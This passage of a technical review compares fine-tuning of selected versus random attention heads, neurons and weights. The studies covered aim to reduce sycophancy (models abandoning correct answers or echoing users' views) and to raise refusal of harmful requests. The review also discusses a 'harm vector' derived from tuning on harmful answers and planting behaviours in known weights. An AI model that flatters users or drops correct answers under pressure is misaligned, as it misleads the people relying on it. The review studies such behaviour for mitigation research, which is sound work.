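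### Whether the selection limited side effects

Chen and colleagues report only one side effect for random heads, the change in accuracy before the challenge, and the random heads did better on it than the selected ones. The random sets averaged 49.49%, slightly above the untuned model's 48.96%, while the selected set fell to 46.99%. The 2.5-point gap between the random average and the selected set is about seven times the standard deviation of the random sets.

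The gap may exist partly because the selected heads changed the behaviour more. At the random sets' truthfulness of 74%, the selected heads have an interpolated accuracy of 48.4%, still 1.1 points below the random sets. This is only weak evidence that random heads are safer to train, because the selected scores have no measure of seed noise. The result also does not support the claim that choosing these heads protects the model's other abilities.

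Arithmetic, coding and KL divergence would be better tests of that claim, but neither the main paper nor its appendix gives these results for random heads. The evidence for sparing comes from the comparison with full fine-tuning:

| Model | Truthfulness, untuned | Truthfulness, full tuning | Truthfulness, SPT | Arithmetic change, full tuning | Arithmetic change, SPT | Peak learning rate, full tuning |
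|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.18 | 80.00 | 80.27 | −10.09 | −1.22 | 0.000005 |
| Llama-2-13B | 18.89 | 84.06 | 86.72 | −8.57 | +1.59 | 0.000005 |
| Llama-2-70B | 23.66 | 86.12 | 91.26 | −4.25 | +1.67 | 0.000005 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.58 | 78.45 | 84.69 | −10.16 | +1.14 | 0.000005 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.12 | 81.64 | 80.69 | −0.76 | −1.52 | 0.0000005 |
| Qwen-14B | 43.41 | 81.32 | 86.46 | −0.15 | −1.36 | 0.0000005 |
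| Qwen-72B | 42.75 | 89.09 | 89.58 | +0.15 | −0.22 | 0.000001 |

Full tuning damaged arithmetic much more than SPT did in the Llama and Mistral models, but slightly less in all three Qwen models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models were more robust because their developers trained them differently. A simpler explanation is that Chen and colleagues fully tuned the Qwen models at a fifth to a tenth of the learning rate they used for the others. Full tuning still raised the Qwen models' truthfulness to between 81% and 89%, so a lower rate might have protected Llama's arithmetic as well.

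SPT on Llama-2-13B also ran for 240 steps, while full tuning ran for 120, so longer training did not cause the damage from full tuning. But the extra steps may have helped SPT on truthfulness, where it led full tuning by only 2.7 points.

Coding scores are too noisy to help much. On Llama-2-13B, SPT lost 2.44 points, which is four of the test's 164 problems, and full tuning lost eight problems.

Without any training, putting a few examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt raised Qwen-14B's truthfulness from 43.41% to 76.80%, or 78% of SPT's gain, although its confidence fell from 11.48% to 7.22%. The same technique did nothing for Llama-2-13B. Because prompting alone achieved so much of the gain in Qwen-14B, tuning random heads might recover an even larger share of it there than it did in Llama.

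### LoRA and DARE as comparisons

Ordinary LoRA, with rank-16 adapters and no selection of heads, preserved Llama-2-13B's abilities about as well as SPT did:

| Method | Truthfulness | Confidence | Arithmetic | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.89 | 0.08 | 33.89 | 64.24 |
| SPT | 86.72 | 71.92 | 35.48 | 65.33 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 79.66 | 70.04 | 37.91 | 65.98 |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.21 | 86.33 | 36.92 | 66.72 |
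| Full tuning | 84.06 | 61.55 | 25.32 | 60.92 |
| DARE | 84.34 | 60.38 | 26.91 | 60.96 |

Almost any restriction on the update may therefore be enough to avoid the damage from full tuning. But LoRA changed the model's truthfulness less than SPT did, so the two methods were not compared at equal effect on truthfulness. LoRA on the selected heads did match SPT's truthfulness, with a slightly higher arithmetic score. Its confidence was 16 points above ordinary LoRA's, but no run applied LoRA to random heads for comparison.

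DARE starts from the fully tuned model, randomly cancels most of the weight changes, and scales up the rest, so it is not a random control. Chen and colleagues cancelled 98.71% of the changes, so that the number remaining matched SPT's budget, and multiplied the rest by 1/(1 − 0.9871), or about 77.5.

The scaling keeps the average effect the same. Suppose 10,000 weights have each changed by 0.001 and feed into the same sum, raising it by 10. DARE keeps about 129 of the changes and scales each up to 0.0775, so together they still raise the sum by about 10. This produces a noisy copy of the fully tuned model, which is why DARE's scores are close to those of full tuning, including the damage to arithmetic.

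DARE starts by tuning every weight, whereas a random-training control tunes only the chosen weights, which can reach a different solution from full tuning. DARE's poor results therefore don't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that one has to identify the relevant modules before tuning a subset of weights. Training a random 1.29% of the weights from the start would have tested that conclusion.

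### Neurons in Gemma-2

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 3.2% of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B. They did not train a random set of neurons for comparison, so the study does not test whether it matters which neurons are trained. It also does not test whether the tuning spares arithmetic and coding ability, because they report no scores for either after tuning.

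Their main results are on three sets of two-choice questions in which a user describes their own views and then asks for the model's opinion. The questions come from a survey of language-processing researchers, a survey of philosophers and a political quiz. The scores are the percentages of answers that match the user's view, so lower is usually better:

| Method | 2B: language | 2B: philosophy | 2B: politics | 9B: language | 9B: philosophy | 9B: politics |
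|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 91.26 | 90.35 | 50.22 | 98.59 | 98.71 | 74.20 |
| Synthetic data | 49.25 | 79.65 | 49.14 | 98.60 | 98.73 | 74.59 |
| SPT | 89.81 | 90.41 | 50.12 | 98.69 | 99.34 | 73.95 |
| Neurons from the residual probe | 50.32 | 53.98 | 86.41 | 79.88 | 69.56 | 92.18 |
| Neurons from the autoencoder probe | 50.00 | 50.15 | 79.60 | 83.36 | 60.81 | 86.13 |

The main method, in the last row, greatly reduced agreement on the language and philosophy questions. On politics, agreement rose by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, although the paper's summary of the results lists politics among the improvements.

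The residual-probe run is the closest to a random control. O'Brien and colleagues trained this probe directly on the model's activations, without the sparse autoencoder, and its strongest weights pointed to quite different neurons. Across eight measures of sycophancy, including an open-ended test and four tests from the Syco-Bench suite, the main method did better on seven in the 2B model, but the residual probe did better on five in the 9B model.

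Two quite different selections therefore gave broadly similar results, as we would expect if many sets of 3% train well. But both probes used sycophancy labels and activations from the same layers, so both may have picked good neurons. Training a random set would distinguish these explanations. The set should come from the same layers (nine in the 2B model and eleven in the 9B model) and the same pool of indices. The probe's decoded weights have one entry for each number in the MLP's input, not one for each hidden neuron.

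SPT hardly changed the scores on the three question sets, but this is poor evidence that training heads works less well than training neurons. O'Brien and colleagues trained the heads on dialogues like those in the original SPT study, where the user challenges an answer. They trained the neurons on prompts in which the user states a false belief, which are closer to the test questions. The neuron runs also used a different loss, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions.

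Chen and colleagues had already found little transfer from challenge dialogues to these three question sets. In Llama-2-13B, SPT lowered average agreement from 83.46% to 81.29%, and full tuning lowered it to 80.73%. Training more of the network hardly helped, so the training data are probably the main limitation. But the SPT run in Gemma-2-9B improved all four Syco-Bench scores, including one for accepting delusional statements, which the main neuron method worsened.

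### When 50% may mean a fixed answer

After tuning, the 2B model agreed with the user on 50.00% of the language questions and 50.15% of the philosophy questions. If the users' views are evenly split between the two options, a model with stable opinions would score about 50%, which is the ideal result, but a model that always picked option A or guessed would score about the same.

Mytsyk and colleagues saw this kind of failure in two of their reinforcement-learning runs. In one, they tuned Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on true/false questions. The model ended up giving the same answer to every question, so the rate at which the user's view flipped its answer fell to zero, a perfect score on that measure, while its accuracy was 49% both with and without the user's view. They detected the collapse because their test was evenly split between true and false answers and they measured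 accuracy as well as flips.

Changes unrelated to sycophancy can affect which letter a model prefers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) steered small models by pushing their activations in random directions and tested them on 300 two-option sycophancy questions. In SmolLM3-3B, this changed the log-odds of A over B by up to 0.50 and the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by up to 0.22. Although the experiment used steering rather than fine-tuning, it is a good reason to report effects on letter preference and sycophancy separately.

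Gemma's score on the political questions is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If the options in that set are also balanced, a model that always chose the same letter would score 50%, but Gemma scored 79.60%. Gemma could still have a fixed preference on the other two sets, whose questions have a different format. The larger model's scores are further from 50%, so it probably did not collapse.

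O'Brien and colleagues could settle this by reporting how often the tuned model picks A before and after swapping the order of the options, and by asking it the same question as users with opposite views. After the swap, a model with stable opinions would change letters to keep the same position, while a collapsed model would pick the same letter as before. Random neurons should go through the same checks, because a random set that caused a collapse would look just as successful on the agreement score.

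### Thirty-two heads in SmolLM3-3B

Mytsyk and colleagues used SPT as one of several baselines for their reinforcement-learning method. They chose the 32 heads by comparing 128 training questions with and without a user's opinion in the prompt, then trained those heads using LoRA adapters on only the query and output matrices.

Under the prompt used for training, tuning less than 6% of the heads lowered the flip rate from 24% to 3%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% with the user's opinion present and from 97% to 99% without it. LoRA on all the heads, with the same 1,600 examples, lowered the flip rate to 1%, a drop of 23 points compared with 21.

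That is good evidence for the sufficiency claim. Only the knockout test compared the selected heads with random ones. It measured the same logit ratio that SPT uses to rank heads, which was 0.43 with the selected heads disabled and 0.59 with random heads disabled. Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that the ranking identifies heads responsible for sycophancy, rather than heads that matter for everything the model does.

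The difference is in that direction, but it comes from one random draw of heads. Without a reported ratio for the intact model, it is also unclear how much either knockout reduced the ratio. If the intact model's ratio was 0.60, knocking out the random heads did almost nothing. If it was 0.80, knocking them out had more than half the effect of knocking out the selected heads.

Mytsyk and colleagues never trained the random heads. The whole pinpoint run took 123 seconds to train, so training 19 random sets would have taken about 40 minutes, not counting evaluation or a learning-rate search. They would also have needed a larger test set, because with the selected heads at 3%, a random set at 6% would differ by only three questions out of 100.

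### Stronger controls for other claims

*Many Biases, One Circuit* used random heads extensively, but to test which heads carry the behaviour rather than to evaluate fine-tuning. In its experiments, a user hints at a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and some models then abandon the right answer. The researchers selected eight heads in each of three models and reset those heads' outputs to their values without the hint. This recovered 69% to 92% of the lost right answers in cases held out from most of the selection. Resetting random sets of eight heads recovered at most 8%.

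They also tested the challenge dialogues that SPT addresses. Resetting selected heads reversed 75% of abandoned answers in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 3% for random heads. These differences are much larger than the one between SPT's trained sets, but they come from resetting heads, so they don't establish that the selected heads are much better to train.

Two other experiments in the study suggest caution. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights into the selected heads of the finished chat model barely changed how often it gave in, so the effect of later training on this behaviour was not in those weights. The researchers then compared versions of two models from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made both models more responsive to hints. Swapping attention patterns between a model's two versions in six middle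 layers moved each version's responsiveness 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Those layers are just below the lowest of the selected heads that read the hint.

The researchers also used random layers as a control here. In one model, some random sets of six layers moved 63% to 74% of the difference, but those sets happened to include the layer with an important selected head. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new sets that excluded the layers already implicated, and each set moved less than 30% of the difference. The final training stage therefore seems to have acted largely through layers below the heads that most directly carried the behaviour. Training only those heads could still work, but nobody has compared it with training the middle layers or random heads.

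A different control could separate the effect of the training examples from the effect of training in general. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), one group of models learned to prefer replies that disagreed with a mistaken user. To check whether any training would disturb a probe for sycophancy, a placebo group had the same prompts, adapter size and number of updates, but with the preferred and rejected replies randomly swapped.

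A placebo for SPT could keep the same stock phrases and explanations but shuffle the final verdicts, so that the assistant stood by wrong answers as often as right ones. If random heads trained this way also reached about 74% truthfulness, most of their gain would come from learning the reply format. The placebo tests the value of the examples rather than the choice of components, so the experiment would still need random heads trained on the real data.

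### The controls in each study

| Study | What the researchers trained | Main comparisons | Random components trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 64 selected heads in Llama-2-13B, and 32, 64 or 192 in six more models | Five random sets of 64 heads, full tuning, LoRA, DARE | Yes, in Llama-2-13B only |
| O'Brien and colleagues | About 3% of MLP neurons in two Gemma-2 models | Neurons from a residual probe, SPT, synthetic data | No |
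| Mytsyk and colleagues | 32 selected heads in SmolLM3-3B | LoRA on all heads; one random set of heads in a knockout test | No |
| *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Adapters on general assistant data, with no selected heads | Random heads for patching and weight copying, random layers for attention swaps | No |
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | Adapters on anti-sycophancy preferences | The same adapters trained on shuffled preferences | No |
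| Genadi and colleagues | Nothing; they steered selected heads | Attention patterns of the lowest-ranked heads | No |

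## Where selected components have beaten random ones in other tuning tasks

Only one sycophancy experiment trained random components, so most of the evidence that selection helps comes from other tasks. Training selected heads or weights has worked better than training random ones on truthfulness and reasoning questions, in reinforcement learning, and in teaching models to refuse harmful requests. The margins vary widely, with random sets recovering 89% of the selected sets' gain in one study and 18% in another.

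### Offset vectors on 3% of the heads

LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) freezes every weight and learns one offset vector for each chosen head, which the model adds to that head's output at every token. Yin, Ye and Durrett chose 48 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B. Each head's output has 128 numbers, so they trained 48 × 128 = 6,144 parameters, compared with 168 million for SPT.

To choose the heads, they give each head a vector of scaling factors *A*, which changes its output from *z* to (1 + *A*) ⊙ *z*, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. They train all the scaling factors on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero, and rank the heads by the norm of *A*. Then they discard the scaling factors and train offsets on the top heads. This ranking measures how much a preliminary training run changes each head, whereas path patching measures how much a head influences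 the untuned model's output.

They used three models and three tasks, with at most 326 training examples per task. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. MQuAKE asks the model to imagine that some fact is different and answer a question that depends on it. CLUTRR asks how two people in a short story are related. These are the accuracies, averaged over Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B:

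| Heads given offsets | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| One whole layer, chosen by a probe | 43.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |
| Random heads | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Heads with the largest learned offsets | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Heads chosen by a probe | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Heads chosen by LoFiT | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

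The LoFiT heads beat the random ones in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by 3.9 points on average. If each comparison were a coin toss, eight or more wins would happen 2% of the time, although comparisons within the same model are not fully independent. This is fairly good evidence that the heads chosen by the ranking do better than an average random set. Yin and colleagues do not say how many random sets they drew or how much the scores varied, so their results do not show whether the LoFiT heads would beat nearly all random sets.

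On MQuAKE, the choice of layer could explain almost all of the margin, since a single well-chosen layer scored 72.7% and the LoFiT heads scored 73.0%. On TruthfulQA, single layers did worse than random heads. The LoFiT heads for each task cluster in a few neighbouring layers, so it would have been informative to test random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. Yin and colleagues tried drawing more of the random heads from important layers, which worked worse than drawing uniformly. This is some evidence that layer choice alone does not explain the margin, but those draws were not matched to the selected set layer by layer.

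LoFiT also trained offsets for one task on heads selected for another. This changes the data used to rank the heads, but not the selection method or the number of heads. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads selected for another task did worse than the task's own in all three models. The gap was as large as 10 points on TruthfulQA, where some of these heads also did worse than random ones. The heads LoFiT selected for those tasks were therefore specific to them, rather than easy to train on anything. On CLUTRR, heads selected for another task did about as well as the task's own, and random heads were only half a point behind.

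Yin and colleagues tuned LoFiT's learning rate separately for each model and task, choosing values from 0.008 to 0.02, but they don't list the rates for the random heads. If the random heads used LoFiT's rates, which weren't tuned for them, that could account for part of the 3.9-point difference.

A ranking based on training also does not guarantee success. The heads with the largest learned offsets beat random heads by only half a point on average. The margin was this small mainly because of one poor result, 40.1% on TruthfulQA in Llama-2-13B. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether the ranking or the training run caused that result.

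### Ranking heads by gradient norm

Shi and colleagues rank heads by gradient norm, the length of the vector of gradients for a head's weights. In their simple model of training, tuning the heads with the largest norms reduces the loss fastest at first. Each weight contributes its gradient times its movement to this reduction. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a head's contribution grows with the square of its norm. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, so doubling a head's gradients doubles its contribution rather than quadrupling it.

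Gradients change as training proceeds, so a good start might not last. Shi and colleagues assume a limit *β* on how quickly the gradient norm can grow or shrink along the path. They show that its average up to time *t* then lies between

√[(1 − e^(−2*βt*)) / (2*βt*)] and √[(e^(2*βt*) − 1) / (2*βt*)]

times the initial norm. The upper factor is e^(*βt*) times the lower one. One set is therefore certain to reduce the loss more than another for as long as its initial norm is more than e^(*βt*) times as large. A set with twice the norm keeps its guaranteed lead until *βt* reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. After that it may still be ahead, but the mathematics no longer ensures it. The guarantee also applies to the training loss and not to accuracy on new questions.

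They tested the ranking with reinforcement learning on maths, instruction following and coding. For each task, they trained the top half of the heads, the bottom half or a random half, then used one test close to the training data and one separate benchmark. These are the accuracies:

| Model and task | Close test: top | Close test: random | Close test: bottom | Benchmark: top | Benchmark: random | Benchmark: bottom |
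|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 36.7 | 38.6 | 30.9 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 57.3 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 22.2 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 59.5 | 58.5 | 57.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 56.9 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 86.6 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 60.7 | 56.3 | 52.5 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 69.8 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 53.0 | 37.9 | 47.0 |

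The top half beat the bottom half in all 12 comparisons and the random half in nine, with all three losses in the smaller model. On average, the top half led the random half by 2.8 points, and the random half recovered 63% of the top half's gain. That share rises to 78% without the coding benchmark comparison for Qwen3-4B, in which training the random half lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 37.9%.

The scores for the top and bottom halves are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 3.8 points. The random half has a single figure with no standard deviation. A different random half might have won more or fewer comparisons, and the collapse on the coding benchmark might be specific to one run.

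Half the heads is also a very large budget for testing a ranking, because a random half shares about half its heads with the top half. If each head contributed separately, the random half should score midway between the top and bottom halves. The averages fit this well, at 53.4 for the top half, 50.5 for the random half and 48.8 for the bottom half. A smaller budget would reduce the overlap and might show a wider margin between top and random sets. Shi and colleagues trained smaller sets, down to the top 10% of heads, but not random sets of the same sizes.

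Another of their experiments provides a rough second control. To train a model on two tasks in turn, they split the heads by alternately assigning each task its highest-ranked remaining head. The rankings for different tasks were nearly the same, so the first task got roughly every other head on its list, and these heads should have close to average gradients. Shi and colleagues tested both this kind of half and a top half before training on the second task in three cases: instruction following in the 1.7B model, and maths and coding in the 4B model. The top half scored higher on all six tests, by 1.0 to 8.5 points. This makes it less likely that the top half beat the random half only because of one bad random draw, although the three cases do not include the tasks on which the random half had won.

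Because the random half was spread evenly over the layers, the top half's advantage may come largely from which layers were trained. Gradient norm seems to be a good way to choose the best layers to train. An earlier study trained single layers of Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, and ranking five candidate layers by gradient norm gave the same order as ranking them by their results. The two rankings were close but not identical in two other models.

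### Safety tuning on 1% of the weights

The largest margin comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They score individual weights by

score(*θ*ᵢ) = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ) × |∂*S*/∂*θ*ᵢ|.

*S* is the average probability that the response to a harmful request is safe, as estimated by a second model acting as judge. The derivative measures how sensitive *S* is to a change in the weight. The standard deviation *σ*, estimated from the model's existing weights, is a proxy for how far that weight is likely to move in training.

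They trained the top 1% of weights on 800 examples of safe responses to harmful requests, and did the same with a random 1%. A rival method picked neurons whose removal most disturbed the processing of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on the HarmBench test that the models fully carried out after training on one of two datasets, so lower is better:

| Model | Untuned | Random 1% | Rival method's 1% | Selected 1% | All weights |
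|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 61.2 | 29.7 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 46.2 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 32.7 | 17.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Across both datasets and two safety tests, the random weights achieved between 15% and 24% of the selected weights' reduction. Qi and colleagues do not report a spread or say how many random masks they drew. For Llama-3-8B, their text gives 35.0% for random weights and 9.1% for selected ones, which differs somewhat from their table. But the gap between random and selected weights is far too wide for either problem to explain.

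The learning rate could explain much more. Qi and colleagues trained for 100 steps with a peak rate of 0.00002 that then decayed, so a weight could move only about 0.001 in total. Adewuyi and colleagues trained their random 1% masks at 100 times the rate for full training, which here would be a peak rate of 0.002. Qi and colleagues' random weights were probably still far from their best performance when training stopped. The result shows that the selected weights learn much faster under these settings, but it doesn't rule out random weights eventually catching up.

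Selected weights may also beat random ones because of where they are in the model. In these models, many high-scoring weights are in the MLPs and value matrices of the middle layers, while the random mask is spread across the whole model. Shuffling the selected mask within each matrix would show whether the choice of individual weights matters or only the choice of matrices.

Qi and colleagues also used their ranking in a test similar to a knockout, adding random noise to weights instead of training them. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding noise to the top 1% of weights raised the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 55.1% to 78.5%, while adding noise to a random 1% had no effect. In the table above, training a random 1% of the same model's weights achieved 17% of the reduction achieved by training the selected weights. Random weights therefore did better relative to selected ones in training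 than in the noise test, even though the learning rate probably held them back in training.

### Selection that limits side effects

A second experiment by Qi and colleagues gives better evidence that selection can protect other behaviour. They took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on news classification, medical questions or school maths. In one version they updated the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores, and in another a random 10%.

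The two versions learned the new tasks about equally well, scoring within 0.7 points of each other in all nine combinations of model and task. But training random weights raised the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench by 8.8 to 11.4 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 for the selected weights. In Llama-3-8B, for example, both versions reached about 78% on school maths, while the rate of harmful responses rose from 15.0% to 26.1% with random weights and to 15.6% with selected ones.

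This is close to the comparison needed for the sparing claim. The models perform nearly equally on the trained task but differ in side effects, so slow learning by the random weights can't explain the difference. The study still lacks repeated random draws and a control matched by layer and matrix. It also ranks weights in order to avoid those that affect a behaviour worth keeping, while SPT looks for heads that produce a behaviour worth changing. An equivalent method for sycophancy would rank heads by their effect on arithmetic and freeze the most important ones.

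Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, also changed selected components to make models safer, but without training those components directly. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the copy's, which gave a "harm vector" *H*. They then kept only the entries of *H* for the output matrices of chosen heads, about 3% of the model's parameters, and calculated

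new weights = original weights − *λH*,

where *λ* sets the strength. The ranking itself does not use harmful text. It finds heads that help the model with ordinary tasks in a given language, such as naming capital cities or antonyms.

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) compares targeted and random heads as places to subtract a ready-made harm vector. The vector comes from a run in which the weights changed together, so a small random part of it may have little effect by itself, and the random heads cannot adapt as they would in training. Even a wide margin for the targeted heads would therefore be weak evidence about which heads are best to train.

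### Planting a behaviour in known weights

In all these studies, nobody knows where the behaviour is located in the model. If selected and random heads perform equally well, the ranking may have missed the right heads, or training the right heads may be no better than training others. A model with a behaviour planted in known weights would let researchers tell these explanations apart.

*LACUNA* describes such models for unlearning. The researchers randomly chose 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing collection of synthetic personal details, and divided them into six groups, three whose details were to be forgotten and three whose details were to be kept. Each group had its own random mask covering 5% of the eligible weights, and the masks did not overlap. The researchers then continued training OLMo models on ordinary text mixed with personal details. Text about a group could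 change only the weights in that group's mask, while ordinary text could change any weight.

After unlearning, they checked whether the method had changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget masks shows more sign of change than one outside them, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the 1B model, a leading method called SimNPO scored only 0.515, while an "oracle" method that could change only weights inside the masks scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle, so a method can evidently succeed on the usual tests while mostly missing the right weights.

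Location seemed to matter more for lasting removal. The researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked repeatedly for the forgotten email addresses. The oracle leaked the fewest, although it was no better than SimNPO on phone and licence numbers. The two methods used different training objectives, so location may not fully explain the difference. Running the oracle's objective on a random mask of the same size would isolate the effect of location.

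The same idea could test a comparison of heads for sycophancy:

1. Take a model that usually keeps its correct answers. Draw 64 heads at random and train only those on dialogues in which the assistant gives in, until truthfulness falls to about 20%.
2. Rank all the heads with path patching, without using the list of planted heads. Count how many planted heads are in the top 64. Chance would give two or three.
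3. Train the planted heads, the top-ranked heads and 19 random sets to keep correct answers, with equal budgets. Exclude the planted heads from the random sets.
4. Repeat the experiment with the behaviour planted in 8 or 16 heads.

If the planted heads clearly beat the random sets but the top-ranked heads don't, the problem is the ranking. If even the planted heads only tie with the random sets, the comparison can't detect a true location at that budget. A tie between SPT's heads and random heads under the same conditions then wouldn't be evidence that path patching had found the wrong heads.

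Shi and colleagues' work suggests that training can place a behaviour in chosen heads and keep it there. They trained one half of the heads on one task and the other half on a second task, then reset the first half to its original weights. In all four cases where the first task had used the top half, accuracy on that task's close test fell back to within 1.5 points of the untuned model's.

A planted behaviour is an unusually favourable case for selection, because tuning the heads where it was planted can undo the change, while tuning other heads has to counteract it. Sycophancy that developed during ordinary training may be spread over much more of the model. If tuning the planted heads worked better than tuning others, that would show that the test works, but not that natural sycophancy is confined to a similarly small part of the model.

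### What the successful cases have in common

| Study | What the ranking measures | Part trained | Random sets | Average margin | Gain recovered by random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Change in each head during a preliminary run | Offsets on 3% of heads | Number not stated | 3.9 points | 89% |
| Shi and colleagues | Size of each head's gradient | 50% of heads | One score, no spread | 2.8 points | 63% |
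| Qi and colleagues, safety tuning | Effect of changing each weight on safety | 1% of weights | Number not stated | 40.7 points | 18% |

All three rankings use gradients or a preliminary training run, so they measure roughly how much changing the weights or outputs would help. That fits Chen, Zhu and Wang's finding that information from a very short run improved their selections. The probe-chosen heads in the LoFiT study also beat random heads on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, so this kind of measurement is not always necessary, but they lost to random heads on CLUTRR in every model.

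A small budget does not by itself give selected components a large advantage over random ones. LoFiT trained only a few thousand parameters, yet random heads recovered most of its gain. Because these studies differ in many other ways, isolating the effect of budget would require comparing selected and random components at several budgets within one model.

None of the three papers reports a separate learning-rate search for random sets or matches the random sets to the selected ones by layer. Their results are good evidence that a ranking can find a set that trains better than a typical random one under the same settings, but much weaker evidence that the choice of individual heads or weights matters once the layers and learning rate are well chosen.

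SPT's result looks typical of the experiments on heads. Random heads recovered 81% of its gain in truthfulness, compared with 89% for LoFiT, 63% for gradient ranking and about 88% in Zhang's experiment on matching points between images. Of the four, only Zhang's experiment used layer-matched random heads, and the selected heads still beat them by 3.5 points.
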